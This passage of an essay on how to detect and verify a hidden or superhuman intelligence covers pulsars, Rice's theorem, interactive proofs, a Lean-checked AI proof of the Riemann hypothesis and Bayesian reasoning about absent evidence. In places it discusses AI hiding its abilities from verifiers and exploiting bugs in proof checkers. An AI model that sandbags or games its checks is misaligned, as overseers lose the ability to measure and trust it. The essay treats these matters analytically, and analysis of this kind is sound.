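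No known star could pulse so fast. Sky & Telescope explains that the source was also puzzling because its pulses rose and fell so quickly that it had to be small, yet kept time so well that it had to hold a great deal of energy. The astronomers labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men". Physics Today describes the label as a joke, and Bell Burnell told Sky & Telescope that they just needed a shorthand. But it had crossed their minds that the signal might come from aliens, and she admits that they had no proof it was natural.

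Little green men would presumably live on a planet orbiting a sun, so Hewish looked for signs of that motion in the pulses. They would arrive slightly closer together as the planet moved towards us and slightly further apart as it moved away. If the planet moved at the Earth's speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the interval would change by up to one part in ten thousand. That is only about an eighth of a millisecond, but it would add up to a measurable difference over thousands of pulses. Hewish timed the pulses and found only the effect of the Earth's own motion round our sun.

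Just before Christmas, Bell found more scruff in a different part of the sky. She got the frozen telescope to work for five minutes and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. This was a relief to her, because it was very unlikely that two alien civilisations would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal to the same planet. Early in the new year she found two more sources.

The discovery appeared in Nature on 24 February 1968, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, other astronomers soon explained it. The sources are small, extremely dense neutron stars that spin rapidly. One pulse arrives with each turn, much as a lighthouse seems to flash.

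Neither test could have completely ruled out little green men. They might have been signalling from a spacecraft, or correcting their pulses for the motion of their planet, and a single civilisation might have built beacons all over the galaxy. But each explanation adds an assumption that nobody had a reason to make beforehand. The second source was especially strong evidence because a new type of star should turn up in more than one place, while separate civilisations sending similar signals would be a remarkable coincidence.

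The signal had looked improbable only because nobody yet had the right default to compare it with. Anyone would expect regular pulses from a heavy spinning object with a bright spot on it. Once astronomers accepted that a star could be small enough to spin that fast, they no longer needed a mind to explain the signal. When we can't see how nature would produce something, we may be overestimating how many bits it contains.

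The incomprehension did justify a few weeks of careful timing, and it led to a discovery that won Hewish a Nobel Prize. The idea of an alien signal was useful because the astronomers gave it definite content, including a planet that moved. If they had proposed only an intelligence beyond our understanding, Hewish would have had nothing to time.

### Is a general test impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use Rice's theorem to argue mathematically that superintelligent machines might arrive without our knowing it. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Whether a program has such a property is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program in a finite time.

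For superintelligence, the proof would go roughly like this:

1. Suppose we have a detector that correctly sorts all programs into superintelligent ones and others.
2. Take any program P and a superintelligent program S. Write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then does whatever S would do.
3. If P eventually stops, the new program behaves like S. If P runs for ever, the new program never does anything.
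4. By running the detector on the new program, we could therefore find out whether P ever stops.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can find this out for every program. So there is no such detector.

Alfonseca and his co-authors use the same construction to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks Rice's theorem doesn't apply to superintelligence, because speed matters. In line 3, P might run for a billion years before it stops, and the new program would still count as superintelligent under the proof. Fox asks us to imagine a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Few people would find it very intelligent, however good the answers. A superintelligence would also have to beat us at bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two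 for the whole game. If intelligence depends partly on how quickly a program works, it isn't a property of inputs and outputs alone, and the theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable.

Fox offers this as a conjecture and doesn't show that a general detector is possible. Some properties that involve more than inputs and outputs are also undecidable. But he seems to have shown that a general detector hasn't been proved impossible.

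Even if an impossibility theorem were proven, it would concern a detector that works for *every* program, just as Yampolskiy's proof concerns predicting every decision. Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from seeing that a program that only counts to ten will stop. A detector that sometimes answered "don't know", or was wrong one time in a thousand, would not contradict such a theorem.

Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary questions. One example from Alfonseca and colleagues is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. No procedure can answer this for all possible programs, but programmers routinely test particular password checkers, and the theorem is a poor reason to suspect that any one of them accepts every password. It is equally poor evidence that a particular machine is secretly superintelligent, since it would hold even if no such machine ever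 existed.

Alfonseca and his co-authors accept part of this. They note that we can't prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet for all practical purposes we are confident that it won't. They doubt that we could reasonably be as confident about a superintelligence, because it would adapt to whatever it met. Their doubt is sensible, but it depends on what such a machine would be like, not on the theorem.

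Fox adds, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that we choose which machines to build, so we don't have to judge arbitrary ones as if they had come from outer space. But Fox worries that we understand current machines so poorly that the difference between them and alien ones may be shrinking. Engineers can still set a machine new problems whenever they like, whereas the astronomers at Cambridge could only wait for the next pulse. Setting new problems is very useful as long as somebody can tell whether the machine has solved them.

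## Can we check work that we cannot understand?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. According to a well-known story, he spent his Sundays for three years finding the two factors. Anyone who knows long multiplication can check the result in less than an hour, without knowing how Cole found it.

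Computer scientists call the two factors a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a person or program (the verifier) confirm an answer quickly. The verifier doesn't have to find the answer or understand where it came from.

A certificate proves the answer, but it may not prove much about whoever supplied it. Suppose a stranger says he can factor 600-digit numbers. If he chooses the number, he can multiply two 300-digit primes beforehand and then pretend to discover them. A better test is for you to multiply two large primes, keep them secret and give him only the product. If he returns your primes, either he has a remarkable ability or the primes leaked.

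### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Some certificates are enormous. A proof that White can force checkmate from a chess position, for example, must include an answer to every reply Black could make. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can settle the question by listing every possible position in an endgame table.

The program that builds the table starts with all the positions in which Black is already checkmated. It finds every position from which White can move into one of these, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position already found. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions. The positions that remain are not wins for White. King and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 positions. Seven pieces give about 424 trillion, and computers have tabulated those too.

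Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built tables for endgames with up to five pieces. According to *Can we solve chess one day* (2010), they overturned centuries of belief that certain endgames were drawn, though some of the wins take over 100 perfect moves. In 1851, two analysts had argued that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops. The tables show that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves. With seven pieces, the longest forced mate takes 549 moves. Nobody knows a short explanation for it, and a grandmaster who plays through it can explain the purpose of most of the moves hardly better than a beginner can.

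We can still be sure that the moves are right, because a simple program can check the table one entry at a time using only the rules of chess. If the table lists a position as mate in five, White must have a move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as mate in four or fewer. If it lists a position as drawn, White must have no move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as a win for White. We can check the mates in one directly, then use them to check the mates in two, and so on up to mate in 549.

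The tables are a problem for the amended argument from incomprehension, which requires both that people can't understand something and that they can't match its results. The tables meet both conditions, since they play perfectly and nobody can follow their moves. But the program behind them only works backwards through a list, and it can't even play a whole game of chess.

Go has too many positions to list the best move for each in a table, so nobody had a proof that AlphaGo's move 37 was good. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, which anyone could verify, but a player can win despite a bad move. Experts came to understand the move by studying how the stone worked with others later in the game, and that convinced them it was good.

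Two games later, Lee Sedol found a brilliant move of his own, and AlphaGo responded with several moves that also baffled the commentators. These really were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost, but at first sight they looked much like its brilliant move from the earlier game.

### Questioning a stronger mind

The colour-blind man who shuffled two socks behind his back was using a method that computer scientists call an interactive proof. If his friends had been bluffing, they would have had to guess correctly fifty times in a row, a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

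In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions an untrusted prover whose computing power may be unlimited. The questions must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim, but give any prover, however clever, at most a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a verifier can settle this way in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, even if it needs billions of years. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the two classes are identical (IP = PSPACE), building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

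PSPACE contains some very hard questions, such as who would win a chess-like game with perfect play, on a board of any size, if the rules put a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Nobody knows a quick way to answer such questions in general. But by Shamir's theorem, a sufficiently powerful prover could convince somebody with an ordinary computer that White wins. That person would be almost certain of the result without having learned a winning plan.

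The main technique, the sum-check protocol, is simple enough to do by hand. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that whenever a result reaches 101 or more, we divide by 101 and keep the remainder. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11. Suppose the verifier would rather not add them up and asks a prover to do it.

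The prover claims that the sum is 11. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as an unknown. An honest prover sends 5x + 3, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) simplified. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.

The prover might have invented a formula that happens to give the right total, so the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 100, say x = 7. The formula gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38. The prover has to justify the 38 by sending g(7, y), which is 14 + 10y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 14 and 24, which add up to 38 as required. The verifier picks another random number, y = 5, and gets 64. Both unknowns now have values, so the verifier can calculate g(7, 5) directly. The result is 14 + 15 + 35 = 64, which matches, so the verifier accepts.

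A prover who claims that the sum is 12 soon runs into trouble:

| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 11 | 12 |
| Prover's first formula | 5x + 3 | 6x + 3 |
| Check at x = 0 and x = 1 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Value at x = 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Prover's second formula | 14 + 10y | 14 + 17y |
| Check at y = 0 and y = 1 | 14 + 24 = 38 | 14 + 31 = 45 |
| Value at y = 5 | 64 | 99 |
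| Verifier's own value of g(7, 5) | 64 | 64 |

The liar can easily pass the first two checks by choosing formulas that add up correctly. But 5x + 3 can't give a total of 12, so the liar has to send a different straight line. Two different straight lines cross at most once, even modulo 101, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 values the verifier might pick. For any other value, the liar must defend a new false number and needs another lucky pick in the second round. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

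The verifier's choices must be unpredictable. A liar who knew that the verifier would pick x = 7 could send 36x + 89. Modulo 101, this polynomial gives the false total of 12 at the first check and the true value of 38 at x = 7, so the liar could answer honestly from then on and never get caught.

The verifier saves no work with two unknowns, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ values, too many for any computer to add up one by one. If the formula has the same simple form, the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one direct calculation at the end. The chance of error grows to 100 divided by the modulus, so the verifier should replace 101 with a much larger prime. A prime of about a trillion reduces the chance to one in ten billion. Shamir and the others applied the method to logic and games by turning logical statements into formulas of this kind, for example replacing "A and B" with A ×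 B and "not A" with 1 − A.

An honest prover always passes the small version of the test, and a liar passes at most 2 times in 101. By Bayes's rule, passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least 50. Passing ten times, with fresh random numbers each time, multiplies them by about 10¹⁷. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the verifier understands how the prover found the answer.

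### Seventeen million lines

Nobody has a prover with unlimited power, but in November 2026 mathematicians had to check a prover's work on the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't follow. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that this conjecture from 1859 tells us that the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from an expected pattern. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate is only about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

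On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. He released it in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, spread over 175,187 files, and had no accompanying paper in English.

Checking a long proof by reading it is slow and not always conclusive. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees would say only that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. Hales and others then wrote a formal version that a computer could check. It came to about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human labour, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

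Alpöge's proof was more than thirty times as long, but the checks took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker got through the whole proof in 28 minutes. A person reading a line a second without sleep would have needed more than six months. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They gave four reasons:

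1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
3. Two independent tools had compared the theorem he proved with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Several checkers, in different programming languages, had accepted every step.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein made his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The axiom check matters because someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth axiom, and every later step would then be valid.

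On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proved exactly the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that it passed all six checkers he ran.

The new version of the proof was more than 200 times shorter. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the original was unnecessary. Alpöge also admitted that he was joking when he said a written paper would exceed 250,000 pages, and Landymore gives the real length as 60,000. Anyone who used the original's 17 million lines to measure the intelligence behind them would have had to lower the estimate greatly within five days, even though the theorem was the same and just as well proved.

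Even the short version doesn't give people an explanation they can use. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

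### What people had to trust

Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge or follow any of the 17 million lines, but somebody had to understand the statement of the theorem, because a computer can't check whether a formula means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If you write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", it looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful, though it would never accept a proof of it.

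A mistake in the other direction would be more dangerous, because it could turn a famous problem into something easy to prove. The Lean code may also prove something other than a paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena notes that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

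The Riemann hypothesis was easier to protect against this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described its formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's result. As with the waterfall and its chess moves, it helps to decide what counts as success before anyone sees the answer.

People also had to trust the checkers. Lean relies on a fairly small program, the kernel, to approve each step. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an AI do this without being asked.

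Using several checkers makes it much harder for a bad proof to be accepted. If each one had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular bad proof, and their faults were unrelated, three of them would all accept it only once in a billion cases. Checkers that share a design may share its faults, so Breitner supervised the building of con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof still assumes that ordinary set theory has no contradictions, and that bugs could remain in the software used to build and run the checker. A second version in another programming language guards against those bugs.

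The checks are much stronger evidence than a report from Claude that the proof was fine, even though Claude produced the proof, wrote most of con-leche, and ran the checks for Rubinstein and Sutherland. Lean's official kernel had checked the proof of con-leche's reliability, other people had written some of the other checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work.

### How far the evidence reaches

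A verified proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true and good evidence of ability in whoever found it, but we can't tell from the proof who that was. Alpöge and Claude worked together, and we know about Claude's share mainly from Alpöge, whom McBurnett quotes as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Still, people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude's contribution was probably considerable.

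The choice of problem also strengthens the evidence. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, after earlier successes, you could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also considers that AI systems might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. We can't tell from the proof alone which to expect. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually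 all domains, and mathematics is only one of them. Claude is much more general than AlphaGo or an endgame table, so its success in one area should raise our expectations about others, but we can only find out by how much if we test it in those areas.

Even in mathematics, stating the question can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Some other areas are harder to test. A treatment for ageing has no proof that a computer could check, but we could compare treated and untreated people for thirty years. If a machine designed a supposedly best possible constitution, we would first have to agree on what "best" means, and then we might have to try it in a country for several centuries. A check also covers only the question asked. A trial that measures only blood pressure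 can show that a drug lowers it but miss damage to the liver.

All these methods also need the prover's help. In the sum-check protocol, a prover who could easily find the right formulas can send nonsense instead, and the verifier will reject the claim that the sum is 11 even though it is true. The small probability of error protects us against provers who make claims they can't support, but not against provers who hide their ability, such as an intelligence that does not wish to be detected. If the stranger hands back your 600-digit number and says it was too hard for him, you have no certificate that this is true.

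## When does finding nothing count against hidden intelligence?

The stranger who hands back your 600-digit number unfactored has given you some evidence that he can't factor it. The strength of that evidence depends on what he would have done if he could. If you had offered a million pounds for the factors, nearly anyone able to find them would have handed them over, so the evidence would be strong. It would be very weak if he had reason to fear that spies would take an interest in him afterwards, because he might then hide the ability.

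The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true when a search had no chance of finding anything. If you look in the fridge and see no bacteria, you can't conclude that there are none, because bacteria are too small to see. But if you see no milk, you have excellent evidence that there is none.

### What silence is worth

We can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much an unsuccessful search should change our minds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 remote valleys, or 1 per cent, contain a hidden intelligence, and searchers visit every valley. They miss the intelligence in 20 per cent of the valleys that have one. In 1 per cent of the valleys that don't, an odd rock or a strange light causes a false alarm.

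The searchers therefore see nothing in 9,801 of the 9,900 empty valleys and in 20 of the 100 inhabited ones. A valley picked at random from these 9,821 has a 20 in 9,821 chance of containing an intelligence, or about 0.2 per cent. That is about a fifth of what the chance was before the search.

The result changes if a real intelligence is harder to spot:

| Chance that a real intelligence stays unseen | Quiet valleys with one | Quiet valleys without one | Probability after seeing nothing |
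|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9,801 | 0.05% |
| 20% | 20 | 9,801 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 9,801 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100 | 9,801 | 1.01% |

In the last row the probability stays at about 1 per cent. It rises very slightly because the false alarms have removed 99 empty valleys from the count and no inhabited ones.

A sign can be strong evidence when it appears, even if its absence is almost no evidence at all. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* illustrates this with confessions. Suppose guilty suspects are ten times as likely to confess as innocent ones, so that a confession always multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If half of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent confess, a suspect's silence nearly doubles the odds that he is innocent (0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9). If only one guilty suspect in 100 and one innocent suspect in 1,000 confess, silence multiplies those odds by only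 1.009.

All this assumes we can at least estimate the search's chance of success. Never having heard a good argument for hidden minds is different from a failed search, and Eva and Hartmann point out that Bayesian theory has no standard procedure for learning from it.

### The price of a hiding place

The last row of the table is the hiding hypothesis, which adds the assumption that the intelligence conceals itself, so we should expect to see no sign of it. This means a quiet valley can't count against the claim, but the added assumption doesn't support the claim either. Whether someone put the chance at 1 per cent or one in a trillion before the search, they should put it at the same figure afterwards.

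The table also overstates how much hiding weakens the evidence from finding nothing. It assumes that all 100 intelligences hide perfectly, and there is no obvious reason why they all would. Suppose that only ten do, and that the other 90 stay unseen 20 per cent of the time. The quiet valleys then contain 18 of those 90 and all ten hiders, or 28 in 9,829 (about 0.28 per cent).

The claim as a whole has lost over two-thirds of its probability. Hiders now make up more than a third of the intelligences that remain, compared with a tenth at the start, but their own probability has barely risen, from ten in 10,000 to ten in 9,829.

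Two more searches with the same odds would bring the total down to about 0.11 per cent. Further searches would barely lower it, because nearly all the intelligences left would be hiders. Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism*, describes the same pattern in astronomy. The daily sunrise and sunset rule out the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun while always keeping the same face towards it, but no number of them counts against the theory that the Earth also spins.

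Someone who assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent to intelligence that hides therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the search.

Some people go further and treat finding nothing as support. In an essay on *Read the Sequences*, Yudkowsky gives an example from a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it convinced him that they were waiting to strike all at once.

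Warren's claim that the absence of sabotage pointed to a plot holds only if that absence was more probable with a plot than without one. But people who aren't plotting sabotage don't commit any, so the absence was almost certain without a plot, and a plot could hardly make it more probable. His reasoning also implies that blowing up a bridge would have been evidence against a plot. The government went on to imprison about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

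### The gardener and the dragon

Believers usually add the hiding hypothesis in stages. In a 1950 parable, which appears in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, the philosopher Antony Flew describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers grow among weeds. One explorer says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but they hear no cries and the dogs never bark. The first explorer then says that the gardener has no scent and doesn't feel shocks. The other finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none.

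Each excuse is small and explains away the latest failed test. Flew thought that a bold hypothesis could be "killed by inches" in this way, and that the person who held it might not notice. The explorer first proposed an ordinary gardener, which plenty of clearings have, and ended up proposing a kind that nobody has ever met, while still calling it a gardener.

Carl Sagan tells a similar story in *The Dragon In My Garage*. He says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage and invites you to look, but you see only a ladder, empty paint cans and an old tricycle. He explains that the dragon is invisible. When you offer to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, he says that it floats. He adds that a heat sensor won't help because its fire gives off no heat, and that paint won't stick to it because it has no body.

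In Sagan's story about a dragon in his garage, he says that the dragon is invisible, that it floats, that its fire is heatless and that it has no body, but he mentions each property only after you propose a test it would defeat. If he had listed them all at the start, you would have asked how he found out. He can't have learned them by examining the dragon, because together they rule out every way of examining it.

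### When an excuse is worth having

Flew drew a stronger conclusion about religious belief. According to *Antony Flew on religious language*, he asked believers what would have to happen to disprove the existence of God. He held that if they answered that nothing would, their claim "has ceased to assert anything at all".

That goes too far, and Popper did not call unfalsifiable claims meaningless. We understand what it would mean for an undetectable gardener to pull up a weed, and one could even have done so.

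Basil Mitchell, a theologian who replied to Flew in the same debate, gave a case where it is reasonable to make excuses. In an occupied country, a member of the resistance spends a night talking to a stranger. The stranger says he is secretly on the resistance's side and asks the man to trust him whatever happens. Afterwards the stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing over its members. The man goes on trusting him, though he admits the uniform counts against his belief.

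This works because the man has evidence from the night they spent talking, before the trouble began, and because an agent working undercover would sometimes have to wear the uniform. Flew's explorer never met the gardener. He started with only some flowers, which can grow without a gardener.

An excuse for a failed test can also turn out to be right. If the Earth goes round the Sun, we see the stars from a slightly different place every six months, so the nearer ones should shift against those behind them. When Copernicus published his theory in 1543, nobody could see any shift. He answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. This must have sounded like the flying dragon, since he needed an enormous amount of empty space only to explain why a test had failed.

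But his excuse implied that a good enough telescope would show the shift. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured it for a faint star called 61 Cygni. The shift was about a third of a second of arc, the width of a small coin seen from 13 kilometres away. By then astronomers had long accepted, for other reasons, that the Earth moved.

In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune's position from its pull on Uranus, proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This planet, called Vulcan, would be hard to see because it was so close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses, when the Moon covers the glare. They didn't find it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. Their failure to see Vulcan counted against it because, if only the Sun's glare had been hiding it, they knew where and when it should be visible.

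### Reasons we might not see

The most developed debate about what we can infer from not seeing something is in the philosophy of religion, where it arose from the problem of suffering. In 1979, William Rowe asked readers to picture a fawn burning to death in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only if it were necessary for some greater good or to prevent something worse. Rowe thought hard about it and could see no such reason, so he inferred that there was none and that God therefore does not exist.

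Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that "I see none" supports "there is none" only if we would probably see one if it were there. Perrine illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it is free of germs. The doctor wouldn't see any germs even if the needle were covered in them. Wykstra named such arguments "noseeum" inferences, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

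Wykstra thinks God's reasons are like the germs. A baby can't evaluate its parents' plans, and the better the parents plan, the more of their purposes lie years ahead, where the baby can't see them. Others compare us to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice knows the grandmaster wants to win but can't tell what most of the moves are for. Philosophers call this position sceptical theism, although an atheist can also accept that we wouldn't be able to see God's reasons.

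Wykstra first concluded that Rowe had no evidence at all. He later called that claim "reckless", according to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Skeptical Theism*. His revised condition concerns only "levering" evidence, which is strong enough to move a reasonable person from one settled attitude to another, such as from having no opinion to disbelief. Wykstra and Perrine's *Foundations of skeptical theism* defends a version based on probability, which requires the chance of seeing nothing, if there is something to see, to be below 50 per cent.

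The valleys show why he had to retreat. A search that would miss a real intelligence 60 per cent of the time fails the condition, but finding nothing still lowers the probability that one is there from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A search that meets the condition may still provide only weak evidence. If you start with even odds that something is there and would miss it just under half the time, seeing nothing should make you only about two-thirds sure that nothing is there.

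Justin McBrayer thought Wykstra's condition was wrong altogether. Suppose you learn that your lottery ticket is one of a million and that only one will win. You can reasonably conclude that you won't win. But you would have learned the same thing if yours were the winning ticket, so your evidence seems to fail the condition.

Wykstra and Perrine answer by asking what you should have expected before you heard the odds. In a simplified version of the case, you know there is one prize and think it equally likely that the lottery has one ticket or a million. If a million people in your position each held the only ticket in their lottery, and a million others shared one big lottery, there would be 1,000,001 winners, and only one of them would hear that a million tickets exist. A winner should therefore be very surprised to hear this, so the evidence passes after all.

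Rowe's most interesting reply was that God would not stay silent while we suffered. Parents can't explain hospital treatment to a small child, but they can hold the child's hand. If God had a reason for allowing our suffering that was too complicated for us to grasp, we could still expect God to tell us that there was one, or to comfort us. The sceptical theist answers that the silence may serve another good that we can't see.

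Sceptical theists are making the explorer's move again, but they have a better defence than he had. They can say that they aren't adding an assumption, because a being that knew everything would naturally have reasons beyond our grasp. If so, the unseen reasons don't lower the prior probability of their view. The same defence may work for a superintelligence's reasons, but it works much less well for its existence. Being very intelligent might enable a mind to conceal everything it does, but the hiding hypothesis also assumes that it wants to, and many goals would be easier to reach in the open.

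A defender also can't say both that such a mind's motives are beyond us and that it would certainly hide. If we have no idea what it would do, we don't know how likely it is to stay unseen. One way to represent this is to treat every chance of its staying unseen, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally probable, which gives an average of 50 per cent. The search of the valleys would then lower the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so not knowing a mind's motives weakens the evidence from finding nothing but doesn't eliminate it.

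### Where does the doubt stop?

Critics worry that sceptical theism would lead to much wider doubt. If God may have reasons we can't see for letting a fawn burn, God may also have such reasons for deceiving us. Perrine's example is a God who makes a young Earth look extremely old. Ian Wilks, as Jonback reports, argues that even the evidence that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth would be in doubt, since there may be so much of it "because of an unknown strategy".

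In *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, Boyce shows where the problem arises. Before an operation, a surgeon tells a patient that there is a 50 per cent chance of having to amputate both her hands. She wakes up and sees her hands. By Wykstra's condition, this should convince her that she still has them only if she would have been unlikely to see hands had she lost them. Most people would say that this was unlikely, but if she is a sceptical theist, she has to consider all the ways she might see hands that aren't there, including God having a good reason to deceive her. It is hard to see how she can call that improbable if she can't judge what reasons God might have.

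Boyce supposes that the accident has also destroyed most of her memory, so she can't appeal to her past experience of trusting her eyes. He answers that she is still entitled to think the deception improbable, because of some modest principles about trusting our faculties that everybody needs to avoid scepticism. She doesn't have to survey God's possible reasons first. Others argue that we can know things by sight without ruling out deception at all.

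These replies may well protect our knowledge that we have hands. They help less with what we could learn only from the hidden being itself. Perrine notes that many religious traditions promise a blissful afterlife on God's word alone, and a sceptical theist can't easily rule out that God has a reason we can't see for making that promise falsely.

The possibility that any suffering serves a hidden purpose can also make it unclear why we should prevent it. Wykstra distinguishes a good that requires the suffering itself from a good that requires only that the suffering be allowed. For example, a mother who lets her son neglect his homework wants him to have the chance to become responsible, not to get a bad mark, and he has that chance whether or not he fails.

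Someone who believes in a hidden superintelligence faces these difficulties too, but without centuries of replies to draw on. If the superintelligence is clever enough to remove every trace of itself from our telescopes, archives and computers, it could also have planted whatever made people suspect it exists. The believer therefore can't treat suspicious traces as evidence while explaining away missing ones as the superintelligence's work.

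### What John Lilly predicted

In the 1960s John Lilly, an American neurophysiologist, thought that dolphins had minds comparable to ours and a language that we hadn't deciphered. According to Shiga's *Of Other Networks*, he predicted in his book *Man and Dolphin* that "within the next decade or two" humans would communicate with another species, which would be "highly intelligent, perhaps even intellectual". One of his reasons, given in a 1961 Life magazine essay that Afflictor quotes, was that dolphins, like whales and elephants, have very large brains.

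*Vocal Exchanges between Dolphins*, his 1961 paper in Science, reports observations of pairs of dolphins that took turns making sounds, produced "duets" and sometimes carried on alone at length. He went much further in later books. *John Lilly*, an essay on his career, quotes him calling whales and dolphins "sensitive, compassionate, ethical, philosophical" and crediting them with ancient spoken histories that their young must learn.

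His prediction had a two-decade deadline, unlike the claim about the gardener. In 1965 his assistant Margaret Howe lived for ten weeks in a flooded house with a dolphin called Peter. She wanted to find out whether he could learn human speech, according to Mind Matters' *Dolphinese* (2019). Peter didn't learn to talk, and when the deadline passed in 1981, nobody was having conversations with dolphins.

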